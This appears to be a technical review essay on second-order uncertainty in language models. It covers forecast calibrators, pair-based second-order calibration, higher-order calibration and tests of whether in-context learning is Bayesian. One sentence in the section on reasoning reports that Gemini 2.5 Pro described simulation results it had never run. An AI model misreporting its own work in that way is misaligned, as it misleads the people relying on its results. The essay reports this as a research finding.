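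Claude Sonnet 4's own forecasts had a Brier score of 0.146. The calibrator improved this to 0.128 when trained on outcomes alone and to 0.125 when trained on both outcomes and histograms. In a separate comparison, training on the histograms alone did about as well as training on both. Either signal is enough to correct the mean, but only the histograms contain direct information about the width.

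The width of a Metaculus histogram shows how much forecasters disagreed, and the width of a Polymarket histogram shows how much the price moved while the market was open. Price movement is closer to Pearl's idea of uncertainty as sensitivity to news, though prices also move towards 0 or 100% as the result becomes clear.

Disagreement among people is a weaker substitute for second-order uncertainty. If a hundred people know only that a coin came from a box of trick coins, they should all forecast 50%, so the histogram of their forecasts is a single spike, just as it would be for a fair coin. People can also disagree because some of them are careless. The width of the calibrator's distribution also doesn't describe the original model's uncertainty, because the calibrator receives only that model's forecast. The researchers acknowledge this and call the variance the calibrator's own estimate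 of uncertainty.

It is also unclear how well the calibrator learned to predict the histograms for new questions. With Claude's forecasts as input, including human forecasts in training reduced the divergence between the calibrator's mixtures and the human histograms only from 9.00 to 8.78. That drop is smaller than the standard deviation across the selected training runs, which was about 0.3. With forecasts from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the divergence fell more clearly, from 11.56 to 9.53.

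The researchers then ranked the 1,614 test questions by three measures of uncertainty and plotted the Brier score against each. The original models' stated confidence predicted error poorly, and variance across repeated forecasts predicted it better. Error rose most consistently with the calibrator's variance, which the researchers conclude is the most reliable of the three measures.

This result doesn't show that the width contains useful information. A Beta distribution with mean m has variance m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1), and a calibrated forecast of m has an expected Brier score of m(1 − m). If the calibrator used the same count a + b for every question, its variance would rank the questions perfectly by expected error but wouldn't distinguish firm estimates from uncertain ones. A mixture of five Betas is more complicated but could do well for the same reason. The plots should have included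 m(1 − m) as a baseline.

### Uncertainty that more training data doesn't remove

Shen and colleagues criticize evidential learning partly because its epistemic uncertainty doesn't vanish as the training data grows. This criticism assumes that more data should remove epistemic uncertainty, but Young (2026) shows in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that it may not.

Young's counterexample can be translated into coins. Every training example is a flip of a fair coin, but the question is about Osband's mystery coin. The 1 bit of uncertainty about the mystery coin is all mutual information, so it is epistemic by the usual measure. A million more flips of the fair coin would leave that uncertainty at 1 bit, while a single flip of the mystery coin would remove it.

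So epistemic uncertainty can't be both the mutual information and the part that vanishes with more of the same training data. Young proposes separating the uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from the uncertainty that only a different kind of data would remove. Uncertainty about the clear but indistinguishable X-rays is of the second kind, because second opinions help reduce it but more single labels don't.

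Most researchers would probably say that by "reducible" they only meant "reducible by some data". Young expects this reply and answers that many systems still respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data. That answer is fair, and it also changes the case against evidential learning. A width that stays constant as data grows can be correct, so the problem is that λ determines the constant.

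Young also proves that training can erase the disagreement in an ensemble of separately trained networks. Suppose the mystery coin lands on its favoured side 90% of the time, and the networks train on many simulated coins, half favouring heads and half tails. For a new coin, the epistemic part of the uncertainty is 0.53 bits. An ensemble could represent this if half of its networks gave heads a 90% probability and half gave it 10%. But predicting 50% has the lowest expected log loss, so successful training brings every network to 50%.

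In Young's experiment with ensembles of eight small networks, disagreement among the networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.53 bits. The proof assumes that the networks can represent the best prediction and that training reaches it. Disagreement can persist when many different solutions fit the training data perfectly. Young shows that, for linear models with many such solutions, the amount of disagreement depends on the scale of the random starting weights, which the developer chooses.

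These identical networks may still have learned something about how unsure they should be. If training also includes prompts that show an earlier flip of the same coin, log loss rewards different answers for the two coins. After one head, the chance of another is 82% (0.9² + 0.1²) for a coin with a 90% bias toward an unknown side, and 50% for a fair coin. Ordinary text contains many series like this, including sports results and repeated measurements, so pretraining could teach a language model how far to move its estimate, even though its first answer is 50% in both cases.

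## What changes when each question has several independent answers?

A model trained with log loss can learn how far to move an estimate if its training data include more than one flip of each coin. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, apply the same idea to questions of any kind. Their method needs two independent answers to every training question, such as the labels that two people give to a photo without consulting each other.

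### Peeking at a neighbour's answer

A student who doesn't know the answer to an exam question can improve a guess by looking at a neighbour's paper. An expert gains nothing by looking. Johnson and colleagues let a model look and measure how much its prediction changes:

1. Collect two independent answers, y₁ and y₂, to each training question.
2. Train the model to predict y₁ from the question alone, and y₂ from the question together with y₁. The loss is the sum of the two log losses.
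3. For a new question, record the probability p(y) that the model gives to an answer y.
4. Show the model y as though someone else had given it, and record the probability p(y | y) that the next answer is also y.

Only the training data need a second person. For a new question, the model just scores the same answer twice, and the change gives a variance:

V = p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)]

This is the earlier rule for repeatable events, that one success moves an estimate from m to m + v/m, solved for v.

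Suppose a model has trained on pairs of flips from three kinds of coin. It can recognize what kind a coin is but not which side it favours, so it always gives heads a 50% chance.

| Kind of coin | Chance of heads after one head | V | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Lands heads 80% or 20% of the time, equally likely | 0.68 | 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 | 0.3 |
| Always lands the same, unknown way | 1 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 |

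For the middle row, the chance of two heads is (0.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.34, and dividing by the 0.5 chance of the first head gives 0.68. The standard deviation is 0.3 because both possible biases are 0.3 away from the model's 50%.

With several independent answers to each question, training can correct the width of the distribution. Beta(30,20) and Beta(3,2) have the same loss on any single outcome, but after one success they give another success probabilities of 60.8% and 66.7%, so the loss on the second answer is lower on average for whichever fits the data better. Bengs and colleagues argue that no loss can reward accurate widths, but their argument doesn't cover this case, because the expected loss on a pair of answers depends on the average of p² as well as the average of p.

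### What the variance has to match

No model distinguishes every question from every other. Johnson and colleagues therefore define calibration over groups of cases that a model can't tell apart, like the X-rays that all received 50%. Ordinary calibration requires the model's probability to equal the average of the true probabilities in the group, and second-order calibration requires the reported variance to match as well. (With more than two possible answers, the model has to get the covariances between them right as well.)

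Their main theorem is that a model is second-order calibrated exactly when it is calibrated, in the ordinary sense, at predicting pairs. For a yes-or-no question, the proof takes a few lines. If the true probability of "yes" is q, two independent answers are both "yes" with probability q². A model that is calibrated on pairs must therefore give "yes, yes" a probability equal to the average of q² over the group, and give a single "yes" the average of q. Subtracting the square of the second from the first leaves

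average of q² − (average of q)² = variance of q

and this is V. The steps also work in reverse, since the mean and variance together fix the probabilities of all four possible pairs.

The theorem lets developers use the methods they already have for calibrating ordinary predictions, because a pair of answers can be treated as a single label with more possible values. A yes-or-no question has four possible pairs, and a choice among ten has a hundred.

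V is also the average squared gap between the model's probability and the true one, so at most 5% of the cases in a group can have a gap larger than √(V/0.05). If V is 0.0025, the variance of the gambler's Beta(50,50), at least 95% of the true probabilities lie between 28% and 72%. That range is wider than the Beta distribution's 40% to 60% because it must hold for a distribution of any shape.

For questions with many possible answers, Johnson and colleagues use a second score:

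C = p(y) / p(y | y)

If the model is calibrated on pairs, the chance that y never occurs in the true distribution is at most 1 − C. For a coin that always lands one way, C is 0.5, so the limit is 50%. The real chance is also 50%, because half of all guesses about such a coin are impossible. For the coin with an 80% or 20% bias, the limit is 26%, but the real chance is zero because either side can come up. A low C is therefore a reason for caution but doesn't prove that an answer is wrong.

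### Photos, digits and a frozen lake

To test the variances, Johnson and colleagues needed questions with known true probabilities. They used CIFAR-10H, in which at least 50 people assigned each of 10,000 tiny photos to one of ten classes, such as truck or deer. For each photo, they treated the share of people who chose a class as its true probability.

They trained image classifiers on pairs of labels and compared the reported variances with the actual squared errors on 5,000 new photos. The rival methods were trained on the same labels, but with each label as a separate example. In a harder version, they scrambled the centre of each photo and added extra classes. The table gives averages per photo, summed over the classes.

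| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, distance-aware network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |

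(The distance-aware network has a design that responds to how far a photo is from the training photos. An epinet adds a small network with a random input to represent uncertainty.)

The ensemble's error nearly tripled in the harder version, but its members disagreed no more than before, so their disagreement didn't show that the task had become harder. The pair-trained networks' estimates captured most or all of the increase in error. These networks also lost little or no accuracy, getting 94.9% and 93.6% of the original photos right, compared with 94.9% for the ensemble. However, some overfitted the small dataset and produced negative variances, which are impossible, until the researchers added a penalty for them.

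Another test used language. Johnson and colleagues trained a 19-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The training answers were random true statements about the digit, for example that it is even or that its name has five letters. A statement could therefore have a low probability either because the model didn't know the digit or because many other statements were also true.

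The C score separates these two reasons. The model had learned digit 236, which is eight. It gave "That's eight" a probability of only about 6%, but showing it that answer first hardly changed the probability, so C was about 1. It hadn't learned digit 2,506. For that digit, a statement that it was even scored 0.53, one that its name had five letters scored 0.28, and one that spelled out "seven" scored 0.09. A model with no idea of the digit should score about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, since five of the ten digits are even, three have five-letter names and one is seven. Statements that the digit was six scored 0.25 to 0.29 rather than about 0.1, so the model may have leaned towards six.

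The researchers then sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits. The share that were false was usually at or slightly below the limit of 1 − C. Filtering by C let through a similar or smaller share of false statements compared with filtering by the statement's probability or by grouping samples by meaning, as semantic entropy does. But a few garbled statements, such as "That's spelled E two", had C scores in the thousands, although a calibrated model's score can't exceed 1. Johnson and colleagues recommend rejecting answers whose score is far from 1 in either direction.

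In the last test, a transformer with 85 million parameters imitated experts who walked across a simulated frozen lake. In each episode, one patch of the lake was unsafe. The experts always knew where it was and avoided it, but the model could see it only half the time. When the patch was hidden, plain imitation would sometimes send the model across it. Each training pair showed two expert routes past the same patch, so one route gave information about where the other could safely go. With a cutoff of 0.05 on the distance between C and 1, the model crossed the lake when it could see the patch and walked around the lake when it couldn't. Johnson and colleagues show this with example routes rather than measured rates, and note that the strict cutoff also rejected some safe routes.

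### More than two answers

Two answers per question are enough to estimate the variance of the true probabilities in a group, but not their whole distribution. For example, in one box of coins, half land heads 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. In a second box, 64% of the coins are fair, 18% always land heads and 18% always land tails. The probability of heads has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.09 in both boxes, so two flips of a random coin disagree 32% of the time in either. A third flip doesn't distinguish the boxes, since the chance of three heads is 26% for both. They first differ at four flips, where the chance of all heads is 20.6% for the first box and 22% for the second.

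Ahdritz and colleagues extend the method from two answers to any number k. They call a question with k independent answers a k-snapshot. A model is higher-order calibrated if the second-order distribution it predicts for a case matches the actual distribution of true probabilities in that case's group. Such a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty for a case equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty in the group. They also prove the converse, that a model must be higher-order calibrated if its estimates equal this average for every concave measure of uncertainty.

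A simple procedure starts from an ordinary trained model. It groups cases by the model's prediction and collects snapshots from each group, where a snapshot is a set of independent answers to one case. It then treats the answer frequencies in each snapshot as if they were true probabilities, so seven "yes" answers out of ten count as 70%. The collection of these percentages becomes the second-order distribution for every case in the group.

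Sampling noise makes the distribution too wide when k, the number of answers per question, is small. Ten flips of a fair coin give a frequency that is typically off by 16 percentage points, so a group of only fair coins would appear to have a variety of biases. With 100 flips, the typical error is 5 points. Because of this noise, the extra error in the guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many answers per question.

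Some quantities, such as the average Brier entropy of a group, need only two answers per question (k = 2). Brier entropy is a measure of aleatoric uncertainty equal to 4p(1 − p), so its average depends only on the averages of p and p², and pairs of answers determine both. The average is twice the share of pairs that disagree, which is 1 for fair coins, 0.64 for either of the two boxes, and 0 for coins that always land the same way.

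Shannon entropy, the measure in bits used earlier, isn't a polynomial in p, and pairs alone don't determine its average, which is 0.72 bits for the first box and 0.64 for the second. Ahdritz and colleagues show that larger snapshots can approximate this average as closely as desired, but their proof requires the calibration error to shrink exponentially as k grows.

Larger snapshots also require more data. Because the order of the answers doesn't matter, a snapshot of k answers to a yes-or-no question has only k + 1 possible results. For a question with ten possible answers, there are 55 possible results with k = 2 and 92,378 with k = 10. The number of snapshots the theorem requires grows almost in proportion to the number of possible results. For a yes-or-no question, about 1,000 pairs of answers per group are enough to come within 0.1 of the right distribution of snapshots with 95% confidence.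 For the same accuracy and confidence with ten possible answers and ten answers per snapshot, the theorem requires about 12.8 million snapshots per group.

That guarantee covers the worst case, and results on real data can be much better. Ahdritz and colleagues trained a classifier on 45,000 photos with one label each, then sorted the 10,000 CIFAR-10H photos into 100 groups by the predicted class and its probability. They used half of these photos for snapshots. On the other half, the error in the aleatoric estimate fell as k rose, and it was clearly lower with larger snapshots than with pairs.

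The photos with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects that were closely cropped or seen from odd angles, but that people could still identify easily. Those with the highest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurry or ambiguous. One of these, a photo of a cat in someone's arms, looks clear enough, but the people who labelled it had disagreed.

### Checking a reported width

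A second-order prediction can be checked against how the true probabilities vary across a group of repeatable questions, which is a fact about the world, although a degree of belief about a single vote has nothing to be checked against. Jessica (2024), in *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, argued on a statistics blog that no second-order prediction can be checked, because a distribution over probabilities exists only in our conception of it and no one can draw samples from it. One of the researchers behind higher-order calibration replied in the comments that the true distribution of answers is often available, for instance when several people label the same item.

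Two answers per question are enough to check a reported variance. With each "yes" counted as 1 and each "no" as 0, we subtract the model's probability from both answers and multiply the two results. If the model's probability is 50%, the product is 0.25 when the answers agree and −0.25 when they differ. The product averages 0.25 over many coins that always land one way and 0 over many fair coins. In general, the average equals the mean squared gap between the model's probability and the true one, so we can measure that gap without observing the true probabilities.

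Johnson and colleagues use these products to scale up variances that are too small, which gives valid intervals for the true probability even if the model is badly calibrated. They contrast this with data that has one answer per question, where the statistician Rina Foygel Barber proved that, without further assumptions, any interval that reliably contains the true probability must also reliably contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1. Such an interval can't be narrow around 50%. The product check doesn't depend on how a model produced its variance, so it would also work on widths that a language model writes in its answers.

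Ciosek and colleagues worked out in 2026 how many pairs such checks need. They define second-order calibration error as the average error in the model's reported mean plus the average error in its implied value for the mean of p². This error could vary erratically between almost identical predictions, so without some further structure, even unlimited data may not reveal it. They therefore add a small amount of random noise to the model's reported mean and variance, which smooths out this variation.

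For a fixed amount of noise, Ciosek and colleagues' method estimates the error to within about 1/√n from n pairs, apart from a logarithmic factor. They also prove that 1/√n is the minimax rate, meaning that no method can guarantee a faster one. Quadrupling the number of pairs roughly halves the uncertainty about a model's calibration. They acknowledge that sorting predictions into a fixed set of bins achieves the same rate, but the result then depends on the choice of bins. Their estimate depends on the amount of noise and applies only to the model with the noise added.

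The same calculation can correct a model's reported mean and variance. It uses them to predict the first answer and the product of both answers, then uses those predictions to replace the originals. Ciosek and colleagues tried this on 20 small networks deliberately trained on just 24 examples. The networks' disagreement correlated at only 0.10 with the true variance. After a correction based on 20,000 pairs, the correlation was 0.74, and the calibration error had fallen from 0.37 to 0.04.

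The size of a variance can matter as well as its rank. In a simulated clinic, half of the borderline patients had a true risk near 50%, and the others had a hidden subtype with a risk of 12% or 88%. Only the second group would benefit enough to justify sending them to specialists. The uncorrected variances ranked the patients correctly but were too small, so a modest increase in the benefit required for referral ruled out the entire second group.

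One test used 300 items about sentiment towards the weather, each with 20 votes from online workers. The aim was to pick the 5% of items on which two new workers were most likely to disagree. Items picked after correcting both the mean and the variance had 46.4 disagreements per 100, against 30.9 after correcting the mean alone and 49.8 for the best possible choice. The votes were real, but the researchers constructed the model's scores so that neither number was informative without the other, which gave their method an unusually large advantage.

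### A weaker test with a similar name

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test that needs only one answer per question. A model is "epistemically calibrated" if, among all cases where it reports the same second-order distribution, the frequency of "yes" equals that distribution's mean. Hoarau shows that this is equivalent to a condition that seems to check the distribution's width. If r is the observed frequency and φ is a random draw from the reported distribution, the average of (r − φ)² must equal the reported variance.

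But for a reported distribution with mean m and variance v,

average of (r − φ)² = (r − m)² + v

so the condition holds whenever r equals m, whatever the variance is. A model could report Beta(50,50) for every coin from the trick box and Beta(0.5,0.5) for every well-tested coin, which is exactly backwards, and still pass, because half of the flips land heads in both groups. It would fail with pairs. Two flips of a coin from the trick box agree 75% of the time, and Beta(50,50) predicts 50.5%.

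The test is stricter than ordinary calibration because it requires the mean to be right within finer groups. Any model with higher-order calibration passes it, but passing doesn't establish higher-order calibration. In Hoarau's experiments on a set of photos, random forests ranked worst, and two methods that randomly disable parts of a network were among the better ones. Apart from the effects of binning, the score measures only errors in the mean, so the ranking is little help in choosing a method for the widths it produces.

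Hoarau also proves an "impossibility theorem" that if a model is epistemically calibrated, the spread of its distribution carries no information about the answer beyond the mean. The theorem follows almost directly from the definition. The spread can still carry information about how likely a second answer is to agree with the first.

### No large language model so far

Nobody appears to have published a large language model trained on pairs this way. The transformer in the frozen lake experiment has 85 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Johnson and colleagues left larger models to future work, but they were optimistic because collecting paired answers for fine-tuning may be easier than changing a large model's architecture.

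The method may run into problems because its guarantees assume calibration over all possible pairs of answers. Even short statements about π produced a few absurd scores. The method also responds to anything one answer reveals about another, relevant or not. Suppose a model knows a fact but not whether the people answering tend to write formally or casually. One casual answer would make another more likely, so the model would appear uncertain even though it knew the fact. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their score can include such irrelevant uncertainty.

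Another language model could easily supply the paired answers. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that when a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, the larger one can generate as many answers per question as the developer needs. The small model would then learn to estimate its uncertainty about the larger model's answer distribution. If the larger model always gives the same false answer, a well-trained small model would give that answer too, with an estimated variance of zero.

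### Missing, dependent and unusual answers

A bill comes to a vote once, so a forecaster can't collect a second outcome for it. Pairing it with a similar bill only partly solves this, because the two may have different chances of passing. The pairs would then measure only the uncertainty the bills share, such as doubt about the mood of the legislature, and would miss the uncertainty specific to each bill.

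Experimental scientists can get several answers more easily, since they often repeat measurements. Foglia and colleagues adapt the pair method to measured quantities, where the covariance between two predicted measurements replaces V. They trained a network on the forces on a wing at four air speeds and tested it at a lower speed. The average covariance rose from 0.0009 to 0.0117, though the second figure varied widely between training runs. In a similar test on drone noise, the covariance rose by 139% for two-bladed propellers after training on only three to five blades, and by 49% for three-bladed propellers after training on two, four and five. The network's predictions were also more accurate in the second case. These results are encouraging, but the theorems don't guarantee anything for conditions outside the training data.

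Two answers are also less useful if they aren't independent. Suppose the second doctor to read each X-ray copies the first doctor's opinion 20% of the time. For a truly ambiguous scan, the chance of two votes for a cast is then 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.3, so V is 0.05 instead of 0, which makes ambiguity look like ignorance. The drone recordings could have a similar problem because Foglia and colleagues made each pair by splitting one recording in two, and anything odd about a recording session would affect both halves.

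Independent doctors can also share a mistake. If they all learned the same wrong rule, they will agree, and the uncertainty estimated by a model that predicts their opinions perfectly will be zero. Second opinions show what doctors would say about a scan, but the doctors may be wrong about whether the patient needs a cast.

Even with perfect data, the guarantee applies to groups, not individual cases. A model that puts every question into a single group and always reports the overall mean and variance is second-order calibrated but useless. A low variance can also hide rare exceptions. If 96% of the coins in a group are fair and 4% always land one unknown way, V is only 0.01, but for that 4% the model's 50% estimate is as wrong as it could be. V also depends on the mix of coins. In a new box where half the coins are fair and half always land one unknown way, the true variance would be 0.125,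 but the model would still report 0.01.

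## Do a model's updates on new examples reveal how firm its estimate was?

An estimate based on a lot of evidence should change little when one more piece of evidence is added, as the gambler's did for her well-tested coin. If a language model behaves the same way, an experimenter could measure its second-order uncertainty without pair training by adding some flips to the prompt and seeing how far the next prediction moves. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model adjusts to examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed.

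### What the first few updates determine

Suppose a model gives heads a 50% chance before it sees any flips and 60% after one head. If its beliefs about the coin follow a Beta distribution, these two predictions are enough to find it. With m₀ for the first prediction and m₁ for the second, the total count is:

a + b = (1 − m₁)/(m₁ − m₀) = 0.4/0.1 = 4

The distribution is therefore Beta(2,2), which has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. It also determines every later prediction, so the model's probability of heads must be 40% after one tail, 67% after two heads, and 50% after a head and a tail in either order.

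An experimenter who doesn't want to assume a Beta distribution can keep adding heads. The product of the first three predictions, 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.667, is the chance of three heads in a row, or the average of p³. Multiplying by each further prediction gives the average of the next power of p, and all these averages together determine the distribution.

This only works if the predictions fit together. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its probability, so that head-head-tail is exactly as likely as tail-head-head. De Finetti's theorem, which Savage used to explain his penny, covers any endless exchangeable sequence. It guarantees that the probabilities have the form

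P(z₁, …, zₙ) = average over θ of P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ)

where θ is the coin's bias and the average is over some second-order distribution. Nobody has to find that distribution inside the model, because the predictions imply it.

Exchangeable predictions also have the martingale property, which means that the expected next estimate equals the present one. Someone who expected their estimate to rise should have raised it already. Under Beta(2,2), for example, the present estimate is 50%, and the next is equally likely to be 60% or 40%, which average to 50%.

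Now suppose the model says 60% after a head but 45% after a tail. Its expected next estimate is 52.5%, not its current 50%, so the martingale property fails and no second-order distribution of any shape fits both updates. The update after a head implies a total count of 4, while the update after a tail implies 9.

### Recovering the distribution by repeated prediction

If a model's predictions are coherent, the experimenter doesn't even need to supply the flips. Edwin Fong, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker developed a method called the martingale posterior, which for a coin works like this:

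1. Draw a flip at random using the model's predicted chance of heads.
2. Add that flip to the prompt as if it had really happened, and get a new prediction.
3. Continue until the prediction settles, and record where it settles.
4. Start again from the original prompt, many times.

Each recorded value is one draw from the second-order distribution. For Beta(2,2), imagine an urn that starts with two red and two black balls, where each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls settles at a value that differs from urn to urn, and over many urns these values follow Beta(2,2). *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes the method as replacing uncertainty about parameters with uncertainty about unseen data.

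With this method, each flip can depend on earlier flips in the same run, which avoids the problem with the settled and divided models, whose separate runs looked identical. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) point out in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that long generated sequences of coin flips can identify the second-order distribution, unlike samples of a single next flip.

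### The first systematic test

Falck and colleagues tested whether real models meet the conditions. They gave models 20 to 100 observations, told them the observations were independent draws from one distribution, and had them generate more. One experiment used coin flips with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. Another used numbers from a bell curve with a mean of −1, 0 or 1. The third used short texts about patients, where 70% of those with a certain symptom had a disease, compared with 30% of those without it. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, for some tests, GPT-4.

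The researchers generated up to 200 continuations per setting and calculated three statistics:

- **Drift** is the difference between the average of the first half of a continuation and the average of the second half. It should be close to zero.
- **Correlation** shows whether a generated value is related as strongly to a distant later value as to the next one, which it should be.
- **Width** is the spread of the biases or means estimated from the separate continuations. It should shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observations n grows.

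They compared each result with the range that a proper Bayesian model would produce. With 50 observed flips and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the range for drift and correlation, and GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100 generated flips, results fell outside the range more often. In the main bell-curve test, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient texts. The width shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

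Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. This is right for exact Bayesian inference, but their coin results are more mixed than the conclusion suggests. They also acknowledge that small errors accumulate in long continuations. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 steps.

### Forgetting old flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found more favourable results for small open models in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. All the models favoured heads before seeing any flips, but their estimates then changed broadly as Bayes' rule requires. The researchers attribute most of the remaining error to the starting estimates.

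Their own calculations suggest another problem, because the updates fitted best when old flips faded. Both Beta counts were multiplied by a constant γ before each new flip, and the best value of γ was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. The total count then settles at 1/(1 − γ), which is about eight flips for the first model and two for the second. Even after a hundred evenly split flips, one more head would move the second model's estimate from 50% to 77%. Some forgetting was reasonable because the coin's bias changed halfway through the experiment, but a memory of two flips is very short.

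Fading also shows that the martingale property isn't sufficient. Once the total count stops changing, the expected next estimate still equals the current one. But every new flip has the same weight, so the estimates can only settle at 0% or 100%. Repeated prediction would then recover the either-or belief about Osband's mystery coin, even if the model had already seen dozens of heads and dozens of tails. Such a model could pass the drift and correlation checks and fail only the width check.

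### Has the verdict changed?

Results for ordinary next-flip predictions haven't changed much. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models up to 100 coin flips. The small models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. The small models also gave visibly different estimates when the flips arrived in separate messages instead of one prompt. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates were approximately Bayesian but got worse over long interactions.

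Reasoning has made a large difference on problems with explicit rules. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested five models on identifying invented proteins from experimental results. The prompt supplied the starting probabilities and the exact chance of every result. All five models soon strayed far from the correct answer when they didn't write out their reasoning. The three that could reason came close to the exact probabilities when they did, and their mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors. On harder problems that had no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it hadn't run. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right answer.

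This shows that models can apply Bayes' rule, but it doesn't reveal how firm their own estimates are, because the researchers supplied the beliefs. A game of twenty questions came closer, because the researchers calculated the correct update from the model's own judgement of how well each animal fitted each answer. Gemma 4 31B with reasoning stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

The same study found a serious obstacle to comparing estimates from separate prompts. It tested whether models' probabilities for related future events obeyed the basic rules of probability. In almost every test that used separate conversations, more than half of the sets of probabilities broke a rule. Within a single conversation, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma. An experimenter could therefore ask for the estimates before and after the evidence in one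 conversation. However, the model can then use its first number to generate a second that fits, which may create coherence that its separate estimates lacked.

None of these newer studies applies Falck and colleagues' full set of checks to a frontier reasoning model. Two other studies use the martingale property differently, by testing whether a model's starting estimate predicts the direction of its next update.

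*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions of six models, including DeepSeek R1, as they reasoned without new outside evidence. In 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, high estimates tended to rise and low ones to fall. The paper calls this entrenchment, but it could also happen if the first estimates were too cautious. If events given 60% happen 80% of the time, good reasoning should raise those estimates on average. The martingale property requires the average change to be zero under the model's own probabilities. That average matches the observed one only if the first estimates are calibrated.

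Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found the opposite pattern, overreaction, when new data did arrive. Five frontier models chose chemistry and biology experiments and saw the results. Another model extracted their beliefs from their written reasoning, which introduces noise. If a starting belief is measured too high by chance, the next measurement will probably be lower, so even a perfectly rational agent appears to overreact. With beliefs that vary by 20 percentage points and noise of 10 points, noise alone makes the measured belief fall by 0.2 points for each extra point in the starting estimate. Akke and colleagues still found overreaction after correcting for this, and beliefs moved most after the first results.

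The size of an update also depends on how someone asks. In Jhang's experiments, all 15 model configurations moved in the right direction after a new fact, by 16 to 29 points on average. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one changed the movement by anything from a 13.7-point reduction to a 0.5-point increase. Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, fitted updates by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models to a version of Bayes' rule:

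log(new probability) = α × [log(old probability) + log(evidence)] + constant

The formula explained about 76% of the variation, but α changed with the prompt. Bayes' rule has α = 1, and any other value moves an estimate even when the evidence is neutral. For example, with α = 0.8 and two possible answers, neutral evidence lowers a 90% estimate to 85%.

### Is approximately Bayesian good enough?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models break exchangeability but argue that the important question is how much this worsens predictions, which they measure as extra log loss compared with a Bayesian predictor. After 256 coin-like symbols, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version. They also prove that averaging a model's predictions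 over different orders of the same examples can't increase its expected loss.

This is a good defence of the models' first-order predictions, but estimating second-order uncertainty takes much more precision because it depends on small differences between predictions. After 25 heads and 25 tails, someone who started with a flat distribution should move from 50% to 50.9% on seeing another head. If the updated prediction is one point too high, the implied variance about doubles, and if it is one point too low, the implied variance is negative. Either error adds less than a thousandth of a bit to the expected log loss. Falck and colleagues make a similar point in their appendix, where the error they can tolerate in the variance shrinks faster than 1/n.

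In Chlon and colleagues' test, the larger model's predictions were off by about 3 percentage points on average. After 256 flips of a fair coin, one more head should move the estimate by only 0.2 points. A constant error would cancel out when the experimenter subtracts the prediction before that head from the prediction after it, but average loss doesn't show whether the error is constant.

Giving the model more new evidence at once would make firm and weak estimates easier to tell apart. After ten heads in a row, an estimate based on 50 evenly split flips should rise to 58%, and one based on 500 should rise to 51%. That difference is large enough to detect even if the model's answers are off by a few points, unless the model treats the run of heads as a sign that the coin was swapped.

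### Training a model to update better

Developers can also train models to update coherently. Linlu Qiu and colleagues trained language models to imitate the predictions of an ideal Bayesian. This should make the updates easier to interpret, but the firmness they reveal then partly reflects which Bayesian model the developers chose.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, studied how models' predictions change without comparing them to those of an outside Bayesian reasoner. They had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a single response. In an example with Llama, the average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. Training the models to make their early predictions match their later ones greatly reduced the drift.

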